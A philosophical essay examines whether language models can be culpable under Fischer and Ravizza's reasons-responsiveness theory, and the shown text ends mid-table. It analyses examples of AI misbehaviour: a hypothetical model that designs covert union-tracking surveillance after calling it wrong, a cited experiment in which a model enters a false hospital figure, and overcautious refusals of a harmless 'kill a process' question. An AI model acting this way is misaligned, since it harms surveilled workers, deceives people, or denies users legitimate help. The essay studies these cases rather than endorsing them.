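# Reasons-Responsiveness and Blame: Can a Language Model Be Culpable for Carrying Out a Harmful Request?

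## What does it mean to ask whether a model is to blame?

To have moral responsibility is to be able to deserve praise or blame for what you do. Normal adults have it, and philosophers generally take very young children and animals to lack it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains. People now ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have it too. When users request harmful things, these programs sometimes comply and sometimes refuse, often giving a moral reason. The most influential theory of the control that blame requires is in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It ties control to a capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, and language models show at least the outward signs of this capacity.

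### Three cases

In case 1, the manager of a retail chain asks a model whether an employer may secretly track which employees want to form a union. The model answers that this would violate the employees' rights. The manager then asks it to design such a system, and it does, specifying which messages and shift records to collect, how to score each employee, and how to hide the scores.

In case 2, the manager asks another model for the same design. This model refuses, and gives as its reason that secret tracking would violate the employees' rights.

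In case 3, a user whose program has frozen types "how do I kill a process on my computer?", and the model declines to help with violence. The request resembles a harmful one only in its wording, because "kill" is the ordinary technical word for stopping a program.

The cases are fictional, but similar things have happened. According to *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a briefing from the American privacy organisation EPIC, the grocery chain Whole Foods tracked possible union activity with measures that included employee loyalty, racial identity and reported safety violations. A model has also acted against its own stated judgment in an experiment. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a story about Dana, a hospital administrator whose job depends on a bonus for short waiting times. The model picked the true figure, thirty-eight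 minutes, when asked which one Dana should enter, but it entered a false twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs when the prompt put it in her place.

A real exchange closely matches Case 3. In an example from *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, was asked "How can I kill a Python process?" (Python is a programming language) and replied that it could not assist with illegal or harmful activities. Researchers call this over-refusal or false refusal. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it was most noticeable in models from 2023 and has become less prominent since.

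### Cause, liability and blame

The word "responsible" has several senses, and in these cases one can apply without the others. A person is causally responsible for an outcome when their act helped to bring it about. In case 1, the model's design is one cause of whatever later happens to the employees, along with the manager's request and the developer's decision to release the model. This tells us little about blame, since the office network is a cause too. People can also cause harm without being to blame. A small child can cause damage without being a candidate for blame, and an adult who flips a switch may set off an explosion that they had no reason to expect.

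Legal liability means exposure to a penalty or to damages, and it can exist without moral fault. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) gives strict and vicarious liability as examples. Under strict liability a company can owe damages without having been careless, and under vicarious liability an employer can owe them for what an employee did. In case 1 the legal question concerns the employer. *Belaboring the Algorithm* reports critics' argument that surveillance of union activity, or even the impression of it, can violate the National Labor Relations Act, the main American statute on organising. EPIC considers the existing protection inadequate, because federal labour law did not anticipate algorithmic monitoring and no federal privacy law fills the gap. The two sides could settle this question without asking whether the model deserved blame. Moral fault can also exist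 without legal liability. The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, argues that models can merit blame but would still leave legal accountability with the model's developer, server or user.

To be blameworthy, or culpable, is to deserve moral blame for an act. Since P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), many philosophers have explained this through emotions: a blameworthy person is a fitting target of resentment. On this view, the question in case 1 is whether employees who learned how the system came about could fittingly resent the model, rather than resenting the manager and wishing the model worked differently. Case 2 raises the matching question about praise, which philosophers have studied far less. Case 3 involves hardly any wrong to blame anyone for, but it is useful because it shows a refusal that the request gave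 no good reason for.

### The control condition and the epistemic condition

Philosophers usually hold that two conditions are each necessary for moral responsibility and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the agent had the right kind of control over the act. The epistemic condition requires that the agent knew, or should have known, what it was doing and that the act was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on a gym wall, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John's excuse concerns knowledge if he thought the button was a light switch, and control if he knew what the button did but pressed it under hypnosis.

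Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John walked past a sign reading "activates treadmill", most philosophers would say that he is to blame for not knowing, and so perhaps for the fall. Philosophers also disagree about what he has to be aware of. The usual candidates are the act itself, its moral significance, its consequences, and the existence of an alternative, though some philosophers leave out the alternative. The dispute is sharper over moral significance. Some require John to believe that the act is wrong, while others think it is enough that he knows it will hurt Mary. The model in case 1 produced a sentence that would meet even the stricter requirement, if the sentence expresses anything like a belief.

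Reasons-responsiveness theories address the control condition. They hold that people control their conduct when it comes from capacities that are sensitive to the reasons for and against it. Hypnosis and irresistible urges undermine control because they would produce the same behaviour regardless of the reasons. In Fischer and Ravizza's version, this sensitivity consists of receptivity (recognising reasons) and reactivity (acting on them).

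The control and epistemic conditions are easy to confuse because recognising a reason sounds much like knowing something. Some philosophers, including Alfred Mele, treat the epistemic condition as part of control. Fischer and Ravizza keep the two separate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* record, and the distinction is worth keeping for models. The epistemic condition concerns what the agent was aware of at the time. Receptivity, which belongs to control, concerns which reasons the process behind the act would have recognised if the reasons had been different. John may be able to recognise a danger to someone else but not know that Mary is on the treadmill.

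### Control and determinism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. If determinism is true, and controlling an act requires having been able to do something else, then nobody has ever controlled anything and all blame is a mistake. Fischer finds it implausible that so much should depend on physics. In *My Way Precis* (2010) he writes that our status as agents should not "hang on a thread", meaning that it should not depend on whether the laws of nature carry probabilities of 99 or 100 per cent. *Strawsonian Optimism for Libertarians* calls this the Invulnerability Intuition and argues that even libertarians, who think free will is incompatible with determinism, can consistently hold it.

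Fischer and Ravizza therefore look for control in the process that actually produced the act, and ask how that process would have responded to other reasons. Even a fully determined process might respond well to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out the main reply, which Derk Pereboom and others have pressed: a manipulator could install a perfectly reasons-responsive psychology in someone, and we might hesitate to blame that person for acting on it. This reply is clearly relevant to systems whose dispositions were trained into them by a company.

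This way of locating control also makes the theory applicable to a machine. Control doesn't require a gap in the chain of causes. It depends on whether the same process, given different reasons, would have led to a different act, and we can ask that about a computer program. A program is in one respect easier to test than the manager, because an experimenter can run the same model again with one sentence of the input changed, while nobody can replay the manager's afternoon with one fact changed. Reblitz-Richardson made such changes systematically by writing a second version of every scenario without the pressure.

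On determinism, timfduffy argues that models have about as much free will as we have, because weights, context and randomness determine what a model does just as genes, environment and randomness determine what people do. The parallel seems right as far as determinism goes. It removes one reason for thinking models can't be to blame, but leaves open whether any model has the capacities the theory requires.

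### How a language model produces an answer

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which mostly just continues text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that when researchers put the question about killing a Python process to the base version of OLMo-3-7B, it named a working command and refused in none of eight runs.

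Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers, helps and refuses. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of good answers and adjust its weights to make similar answers more likely. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and developers adjust the weights to favour the ones that people or grading programs score highly.

The company that runs a model can place standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. These instructions can change the model's behaviour a good deal without changing its weights. In *XSTest* (2023), a test of harmless questions that look harmful, one Mistral model fully refused two of the harmless questions. With a system prompt emphasising safety, it fully refused 9.6 per cent of them.

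The software then draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because of this process, called sampling, the same model can act differently in the same situation. The model in Dana's place entered the false figure in 20 of 32 runs, though the order of the options also changed between runs and may explain some of the variation.

Many current models work through a request in a written reasoning trace before they answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so the trace can change the answer. The Llama model in *Think Before Refusal* was trained with safety examples that each began with a short reflection on the question. After this training, it described killing a Python process as a programming matter and explained how to do it. Models can also use tools. They write a command in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it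 out, for example by running a program or sending an email. With the right tools, the model in case 1 could install the tracking system as well as design it.

A refusal is a continuation like any other, which post-training has made probable for certain requests. Typically, the fine-tuning examples pair a harmful request with a stock apology followed by a rationale. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the effect of each part. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 per cent of the harmless questions in the *XSTest* set when the refusals included both the apology and the rationale, and 71 per cent when the apology was removed. Removing the apology made the model only slightly less safe. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 per cent on one benchmark and rose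 from 2 to 6 per cent on another. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock apology trains models to react to surface wording, which plausibly explains how something like case 3 comes about.

Two further facts complicate case 2. Some refusals come from separate filters that chat services run on inputs and outputs, rather than from the model. Even when the model refuses, the refusal and the moral reason that accompanies it may have different origins. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that OLMo-3's internal representation of moral content forms while the model learns from text, whereas the mechanism that triggers refusal is largely a product of post-training.

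### Culpable agent or agent-like tool

Suppose a model recognised moral reasons and acted on them well enough to satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's account, and also met the epistemic condition. One view is that it would then be a culpable agent, so in case 1 it would deserve blame for the design, whatever blame the manager also deserves. timfduffy holds roughly this view but leans towards blaming the particular running instance rather than the model as a whole.

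The rival answer is that the model would be an agent-like tool, a system that adjusts its behaviour to reasons but is not an appropriate target of blame. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) takes a position of this kind, granting that a language model may fit a functional definition of an agent but denying that it is a moral agent.

The tool answer treats the model as exempt from blame rather than excused. Others may still demand consideration from someone with an excuse ("I didn't see you there"). Strawson contrasted such people with those who are exempt, of whom nobody can reasonably demand better. We take what he called the objective attitude towards them, seeing them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". On the tool answer, that is the right attitude to the model in case 1, so its developer should retrain it, and any blame belongs to human beings. If the model is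 a culpable agent, retraining it may still be wise, but the employees would also have a legitimate complaint against it.

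## What is moderate reasons-responsiveness?

Moderate reasons-responsiveness is Fischer and Ravizza's standard for how sensitive to reasons a person's decision-making must be for the person to count as controlling what they do. Roughly, the process that led to the act must be able to recognise a sensible range of reasons, some of them moral, and act on at least one of them. Fischer and Ravizza call the resulting control "guidance control", and they also require that the process be the agent's own. They test the process rather than the agent because of a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

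### Jones and Black

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against what he called the principle of alternate possibilities. This principle, which seems obvious, is that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done something else.

In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Frankfurt leaves open what it is, so let it be stealing from a till. Black would rather not get involved, so he watches while Jones makes up his mind. He can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two decisions and never before the other. Black will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against stealing, in which case he will make Jones steal by using a potion, hypnosis or direct interference in his brain. Jones decides to steal for reasons of his own, so Black does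 not intervene.

Jones could not have avoided stealing, because Black would have made him do it if Jones had been inclined not to. But Black did nothing, and his presence made no difference to what happened. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, since the lack of an alternative "played no role at all" in leading him to act.

Now suppose that Jones had been inclined not to steal the money and Black had used the potion. Jones would have stolen the same money, and he would again have had no alternative, but few people would blame him. The difference is that the potion, rather than Jones's own deliberation, would have led to the theft. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on how the act actually came about.

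Frankfurt makes a similar point about threats. A man decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If terror drives the earlier decision out of his mind and he acts from fear alone, the threat excuses him. If he would have given in to the threat but in fact acts only on his earlier decision, the threat doesn't excuse him, even though it was just as irresistible.

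One reply is that Jones did have a small alternative, since he could have shown the twitch. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), Fischer calls such possibilities mere "flickers of freedom" and denies that they could be what makes Jones responsible. He argues for this in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006) with the case of someone who has no alternatives and, we suppose, is not responsible because he has none. If we add the possibility that he might have blushed involuntarily, which would have prompted someone to intervene, it is hard to believe that this could make him responsible. Fischer admits that this isn't decisive, and philosophers still disagree about Frankfurt's example. But the argument does give anyone who thinks alternatives matter a reason to explain which ones matter and why.

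### Testing the process

Fischer uses an example of two drives in a car to distinguish guidance control from regulative control. On the first drive he turns right, but he could have turned left. On the second he turns right in the same way, but unknown to him the steering is faulty, and the car would have gone right whatever he did with the wheel. He has guidance control both times, because he steers the car to the right and it goes there as a result. He has regulative control, the power to make the car go another way, only on the first drive. Fischer claims that responsibility requires only guidance control.

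He still needs to say what guidance control is, and Black makes this difficult. A natural test of whether Jones responds to reasons is to ask what he would have done if there had been a much stronger reason not to steal. With Black in the room, Jones would have stolen however strong the reason was. By this test he responds to no reasons at all, yet he seems responsible.

The solution is to apply the test to the process, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism. Fischer says he means little more by the word than "way", so it doesn't imply a separate component in the head. In Jones's case the mechanism is ordinary deliberation, free of interference. We hold it fixed and ask what it would have led to if, say, the till had held money for a sick child. If Jones would then have left the money alone, his deliberation was responsive to reasons. The test excludes Black's potion because a theft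 caused by the potion would come from a different mechanism.

The other scenarios are evidence about what the actual process was like, and they need not have been open to Jones. Similarly, a vase in thick padding is still fragile even though it would survive a fall, and we find this out by asking what would happen to it without the padding. Cyr and Tognazzini, in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, describe the distinction between agent and mechanism as one of Fischer and Ravizza's main innovations. The distinction lets Fischer and Ravizza explain control as a capacity to respond to reasons while agreeing with Frankfurt that a responsible agent may have had no alternative.

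Chat services can contain something very like Black. Suppose that in case 2, where the model refuses to design the tracking system, the company also runs a filter that would have replaced any such design with a refusal, so the user would have received a refusal either way. Because the filter never had to intervene, we have to examine the model to find out whether the refusal came from a process that responds to reasons.

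### Why strong responsiveness asks too much and weak too little

A reason to do otherwise is sufficient if it is strong enough to justify a different act. Fischer and Ravizza consider three standards for how well a mechanism must respond to such reasons.

The most demanding kind is strong reasons-responsiveness. A mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if, whenever it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice. An agent who misses the reason fails in receptivity, while one who recognises it but doesn't choose accordingly, or doesn't act on the choice, fails in reactivity.

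*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on what autism implies for the theory, gives a counterexample to this standard. A weak-willed man shoplifts even though he knows it is wrong and his desire to do it is not overwhelming. He has recognised a sufficient reason not to steal and failed to act on it, so his mechanism is not strongly responsive. If control required strong responsiveness, he would not be responsible for the theft, which is surely wrong. The standard would also excuse everyone else who knowingly does wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though these are usually the people we are most ready to blame.

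Weak reasons-responsiveness, at the other extreme, requires only one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason and does otherwise. The weak-willed man easily meets this condition, since he would presumably have put the goods back if a police officer had been standing beside him.

A much stranger shoplifter from the same paper also counts as weakly responsive to reasons. He could resist his desire to steal in only one circumstance. If an angsty teenager were reading the novel *Ham on Rye* at the café next door, he would see this as a reason not to steal, and he would stop. Weak responsiveness requires only one such scenario, but it is hard to see this man as in control of what he does. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

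Requiring more scenarios would not help. The philosopher Michael McKenna, following Fischer and Ravizza, imagines a woman whose decision to help a man depends on whether he is wearing a New York Yankees cap. We could add that it also depends on whether he has just been singing a Beatles song or smells of garlic. She would then respond to more things, but her responses would make no more sense.

Fischer had relied on weak responsiveness in earlier work, and the 1998 book begins with it as a first approximation. The book's third chapter, *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, replaces it with a standard between weak and strong responsiveness. The crucial step is to divide responsiveness into two capacities, recognizing reasons and reacting to them, and to require more of the first than of the second.

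The three standards can be compared using sets. Let W be the scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise. Let R be those in W where the agent recognises that reason, and let A be those in R where the agent also acts on it. Strong responsiveness means that A equals W, and weak responsiveness means that A has at least one member. Moderate responsiveness means that A has at least one member and that the reasons recognised across R form an understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons.

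### The conditions, clause by clause

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, state the formal conditions from the book. In plainer words, they are as follows.

1. An agent has guidance control of an act if and only if the act comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately reasons-responsive.
2. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if and only if it is at least regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral, and at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral.
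3. A mechanism is regularly receptive if and only if there are possible scenarios in which a mechanism of the same kind operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and these scenarios make up an understandable pattern.
4. A mechanism is weakly reactive if and only if, in at least one scenario of this kind, the agent also chooses and does otherwise for that reason.

Todd and Tognazzini explain regular receptivity with a concert ticket. Suppose you buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. To test whether the process behind the purchase was receptive, we hold it fixed and change the price to $5 million. If you would have recognised that price as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket, we have one scenario of the kind that receptivity requires.

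Now suppose the price were $6 million, and you would not have recognised this as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket. This would be baffling, because anyone who understands why $5 million is too much should see that $6 million is too. Todd and Tognazzini say that unless you can explain this, you are not responsible for buying the ticket you actually bought for $50. This may seem harsh, since nobody offered you a ticket for $6 million, but the thought is that your success at $5 million now looks like an accident, so it no longer gives us grounds to think you understand how a price counts against a purchase.

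Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Eric, who is thinking of buying Super Bowl tickets at $1,000 and sees the price as a reason not to. He would not have seen a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as a reason not to buy them. He seems to have missed the significance of the price even at $1,000, where he recognised it as a reason. Fischer and Ravizza accordingly want the agent to see how reasons fit together and why some are stronger than others. Someone who accepts that one reason is sufficient should also accept that any stronger reason is.

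Fischer and Ravizza don't require the pattern to be perfect, since everyone makes some mistakes, and they leave how regular it must be to judgment. Todd and Tognazzini object that an agent could therefore meet the standard while being unable to recognize the reason that counted against the act.

### The imaginary interview

Fischer and Ravizza propose an imaginary interview to decide whether a pattern is understandable. A third party asks the agent about actual and hypothetical situations, including whether various considerations would be sufficient reasons not to buy the ticket. The mechanism is regularly receptive if the answers form a pattern the interviewer can understand.

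The interviewer takes account of the agent's own preferences, values and beliefs, because a devoted music lover and someone who dislikes concerts will set different limits on what they would pay, and both can have intelligible reasons. But the pattern must also be "minimally grounded in reality", and the interviewer, as McKenna notes, is an idealised person who is sane and reasonable. Suppose a buyer explains that he would pay $6 million but not $5 million because the number six protects him from losing money. An interviewer who knew of this belief could follow the answer, but the buyer would presumably still fail because the belief has so little to do with reality.

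The interview tests recognition of reasons. The weak-willed shoplifter could do very well in it, explaining that stealing is wrong, that stealing from a poor shopkeeper is worse, and that wanting the goods badly does not justify taking them. But the interviewer would learn little from his answers about whether he ever resists. Fischer and Ravizza therefore need a separate condition about action.

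### What reactivity requires

Weak reactivity requires at least one scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. If you would have turned down the $5 million ticket because of its price, the process behind your purchase was weakly reactive. The scenario would not count if you recognised that the price was absurd but failed to buy the ticket only because your phone rang.

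Fischer and Ravizza think that one scenario is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Many critics reject this claim, and Fischer has said that his main conclusions would hold without it. A pattern of recognition makes it plausible that the agent had the "cognitive power" to recognise the reason that was actually present and, if the claim is true, a single reaction makes it plausible that the agent had the "executive power" to act on it.

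The reason that ultimately matters is the one actually present. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006), Fischer imagines a man, Brown, who ignores an incentive to do otherwise and then complains that, given determinism, he could not have acted on it. Fischer grants that this may be so, but replies that Brown's choice came from a mechanism with the general capacity to respond differently to that same incentive. Imagining million-dollar prices, as in the ticket example, is a way to test whether a mechanism has this capacity.

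An example from Alfred Mele shows how little weak reactivity requires. Fred is so afraid of leaving his house that he has not gone out for ten years, even for his daughter's wedding. But he fears fire more, and would have left if his house had been burning on the day of the wedding. That one scenario is enough to make his mechanism weakly reactive, so if he also meets the other conditions, he is morally responsible for staying at home.

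In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept this result. They want to distinguish Fred from someone whose urges are truly irresistible, or whose brain a manipulator controls, but they would not blame Fred for missing the wedding. For them, a morally responsible person is someone who is open to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of an act. Whether anyone should actually have such an attitude towards him is a further question. A person can also be responsible for a morally neutral act, which deserves neither praise nor blame.

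This qualification matters for culpability. Fischer calls responsibility the "gateway" to blameworthiness. An agent who has guidance control and meets the epistemic condition is responsible, but whether they deserve blame depends on such things as how they came by their values and how hard it was to resist their desires. A language model that met every condition in this theory would be eligible for blame but might not deserve any.

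Coates and Swenson try to make the low bar less troubling by treating responsibility as a matter of degree. Marcia has promised to collect you from the airport, but she is depressed and has trouble getting off the couch, and she doesn't turn up. She would have got up for a million dollars, or if her flat had been on fire, so her mechanism is weakly reactive. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a film he has seen many times, and he seems to deserve more blame. On their account, an agent is more reactive the less the world would have to change for the agent to act on a sufficient reason. A slightly better reason would probably have moved Thomas, while Marcia needed something as drastic as a fire. This seems a sensible addition to the theory, and it lets a researcher measure how reactive an agent is as well as whether it meets the bar.

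### Two asymmetries

Receptivity requires a pattern of recognising reasons, while reactivity requires acting on a sufficient reason in only one scenario. This difference is easy to miss in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Matilda is enjoying a waltz and would stop for exactly $1,000, which she needs, but not for $1,001 or any other sum. The Encyclopedia concludes that her mechanism is not appropriately responsive. Under the formal conditions, whether this is right depends on why she would keep dancing when offered $1,001. If she doesn't see that $1,001 is at least as good a reason to stop as $1,000, she fails the receptivity condition and the conclusion is correct. If she sees this but keeps dancing anyway, her pattern of recognition is intact, and she meets the conditions because stopping for $1,000 is enough for weak reactivity. Her behaviour would still be very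 peculiar, and one can understand why critics want a stronger condition on reactivity.

The other asymmetry is that some of the reasons the agent can recognise must be moral, but the reason the agent would act on can be of any kind. Suppose the manager in case 1 recognises that secret tracking wrongs the employees. This would never stop him, but the prospect of a large fine would. He has the required receptivity because he recognises a moral reason as well as a financial one, and he is weakly reactive because he would stop to avoid the fine. He has guidance control if the mechanism is also his own. This seems right, since indifference to the employees is hardly an excuse.

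Now imagine a manager who can recognise the risk of a fine but can see no reason to consider the employees' interests except to stay out of trouble. He might behave exactly as the first manager does, but he would fail the condition on receptivity. Similarly, although psychopaths are often impulsive, *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* explains that philosophers and lawyers have worried mainly about whether they genuinely grasp moral reasons at all. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, an agent who grasps none lacks the control that moral responsibility requires, however skilfully they pursue other goals.

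### Making the mechanism one's own

Guidance control requires more than a moderately responsive mechanism. Someone could secretly install such a mechanism in another person by brainwashing or electronic brain stimulation. The victim might then weigh reasons sensibly, but Fischer says the reasoning would not be the victim's own.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it. This requires actually having certain beliefs, not just professing them, and people normally acquire these beliefs as they grow up. Fischer quotes the three parts of taking responsibility from the 1998 book. The agent must see themselves as the source of their behaviour, in the sense that their choices have effects in the world. They must accept that they are a fair target of attitudes such as resentment for how they act in certain contexts. And this view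 of themselves must be based, in an appropriate way, on the evidence.

Ownership makes responsibility depend partly on history. Two people could have equally responsive mechanisms, but only one might have guidance control because the other acquired theirs through brainwashing. History can also make someone responsible even when they aren't responding to reasons. A person who gets very drunk may reach a point where they respond to no reasons at all, but may still be responsible for what happens then. Fischer and Ravizza trace that responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink.

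The most disputed requirement is that agents accept that they are fair targets of attitudes such as resentment. Mele describes a philosopher, Phil, who becomes convinced that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Phil still cares about other people and acts on his beliefs about how to treat them, but he no longer thinks that anyone could fairly resent him. Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that he is not responsible. Many readers have found this hard to accept because it appears to let people escape responsibility by adopting a theory. Fischer is willing to consider dropping the requirement, in which case agents would still have to believe that their choices have effects and base that belief on evidence. Whether a language model could meet either version is a separate question from whether it responds to reasons.

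### Questions for the model in case 1

Each condition raises a question about the model in case 1, which called secret tracking a violation of the employees' rights and then designed the system.

| Condition | Question about the model |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which process produced the design, and does the same kind of process operate when we change the request? |
| Sufficient reason to do otherwise | Was there a consideration strong enough to justify refusing? |
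| Receptivity | In changed versions of the request, does the model recognise sufficient reasons to refuse? |
| Understandable pattern | If it recognises that secret tracking is a sufficient reason to refuse, does it recognise the same of secret tracking followed by dismissals? |
| Moral reasons | Are some of the reasons it recognises moral, such as the employees' rights? |
| Weak reactivity | Is there at least one version in which it recognises a sufficient reason to refuse, and refuses for that reason? |
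| Ownership | Does it believe, on good evidence, that its answers affect the world and that people could fairly resent it for them? |

The model's compliance doesn't settle any of these questions against it. The weak-willed shoplifter also said one thing and did another, but he had control of what he did. Suppose the manager had asked for a system to find union supporters and have them beaten up, and the model would have refused because of the harm to them. That one refusal would be enough for weak reactivity if it came from the same kind of process as the model's actual compliance. A refusal like the one in case 3 would not be enough, because there was no sufficient reason to refuse in that case.

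## Which process in a language model should be tested?

Fischer and Ravizza's test holds the mechanism fixed while the reasons change, so its result for a language model can depend on what we count as the mechanism. For most purposes, the best choice is the model as it runs on a single conversation, including its standing instructions, any reasoning it writes, and the random sampling that selects its words. A separate safety filter is a different process and matters only when it intervenes.

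The theory gives little help with this choice. The definitions that Todd and Tognazzini set out require every scenario to involve "the same kind of mechanism", but they contain no rule for deciding when two mechanisms are of the same kind. We can usually rely on ordinary judgment with people, as when we distinguish Jones's deliberation from the effects of Black's potion, but we have much less practice with chat services.

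### The weights and the system prompt

The weights are roughly what people mean by "the model", but they seem a poor candidate because they produce behaviour only when software applies them to a text, and the same weights behave very differently with different texts. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons David Chalmers gives for denying that we talk to the model in this sense when we use a chatbot. It is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much across contexts to fit any one character. The last reason matters most here, because if the weights were the mechanism, a sensible answer to a legal question and a villain's speech in a story would belong to the same pattern, and hardly any model would have an understandable pattern of recognising reasons.

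*The Specification Trap* (2025) focuses on the training that produced a model's weights. It uses guidance control to describe moral capacity in AI, but argues that a system shaped entirely by optimisation against a fixed reward has only the "functional description" of reasons-responsiveness and lacks the process that constitutes it. This argument is hard to reconcile with Fischer and Ravizza's test, which concerns the process operating when the agent acts. Human sensitivity to reasons also comes partly from natural selection, which does not respond to reasons. Their theory does consider a mechanism's origin, but under a separate condition, ownership.

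If we include the system prompt, we test something closer to what actually runs. Suppose that in case 2 the service instructs the model never to discuss trade unions, and that without this instruction the model would have designed the tracking system. We could treat the instruction as part of the mechanism, which we hold fixed, or as one of the reasons, which we vary. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) gives some support to the second option. A language model has to read and interpret its safety instructions, unlike an elevator, which is safe because of how it was built. In this respect the instruction resembles a company policy that an employee has to follow.

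It can play either role, depending on what we want to find out. To learn whether the refusal responds to the employees' rights, we keep the instruction and change the facts about the employees. If the model also refuses to say when the next union meeting is, the original refusal probably had little to do with anyone's rights. To learn whether the model responds to the instruction, we change the instruction. A model might pass the second test and fail the first. It would be reacting to a reason, since policies provide reasons, but we would have learned nothing about its receptivity to moral reasons.

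### One conversation

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance among existing proposals about which part of a language model could be a mind. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. Hardware would be a poor unit because one chip can serve many conversations at once, and successive messages in a conversation may go to servers in different states.

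Their argument rests on how a model uses information from earlier tokens. At each token, the model computes and stores sets of numbers, which components called attention heads use when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier tokens). Some of the information these links carry resembles a plan. When researchers asked Claude to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal feature representing "rabbit" became active before the model began the next line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

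The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, which is too little for a lasting mind. He also points out that several models may help produce a single character, as *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) explains. An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin bears on the first point. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had been drawn into presenting itself as a conscious being, and edited the stored numbers from the model's earlier turns without changing the transcript. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original numbers and a "language model" every time with the edited ones. The stored numbers evidently carry some of the model's dispositions from one turn to the next.

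Beckmann and Butlin call this result preliminary. The stored numbers complicate a test of reasons-responsiveness less than one might expect, because running the same weights on the same transcript produces almost the same numbers. An experimenter can therefore recreate the process behind an answer quite closely by giving the model the conversation that preceded it.

A change of model is more serious. Some services send one message to a standard model and the next to a reasoning model, which has to build its own internal states from the transcript. Suppose that in case 1, one model said secret tracking would violate the employees' rights, and a second model then designed the system. The first model's answer would be no evidence that the process behind the design could recognise those rights, so we would have to test the second model separately. To the manager, this would still look like a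 single speaker acting against its own judgment. Chalmers would also count a single speaker, because he identifies the speaker with the "thread", the series of instances that take over a conversation from one another.

The process may also change while the weights stay the same. Post-training gives a model a default character, usually a helpful assistant, but some conversations draw it into another. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which a model's internal signal of preference for writing a phishing email was weak when the model was in its assistant character and strong when it was in a malicious one. They take seriously the view that these characters are separate minds. As an opposing example, they discuss Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. Most people would consider him the same person before and after.

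We can leave this dispute open because, on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, one agent can act from different mechanisms at different times. If a long conversation turns a model malicious and it then designs the tracking system, it may be acting from a different mechanism than the one that would have answered the manager's first message. Testing the model only in new conversations could then give the wrong result.

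A particular conversation happens only once, but the theory needs a kind of process that can operate again with different reasons. The natural choice is a process with the same weights, standing instructions and sampling settings, and the same conversation except for the facts we are testing. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) proposes four levels for counting language models. It may well be right to test at one level and assign blame at another, since we test a kind of process but would blame an individual.

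### When the filter makes the refusal

Suppose that in case 2 the model wrote the complete design, and a separate filter replaced it with a refusal before the manager saw anything. The filter did what Black only stood ready to do. The table compares this version with the one in which a standing instruction about unions led to the refusal.

| Process we test | The instruction led to the refusal | The filter replaced the design |
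|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Would have complied without the instruction | Complied |
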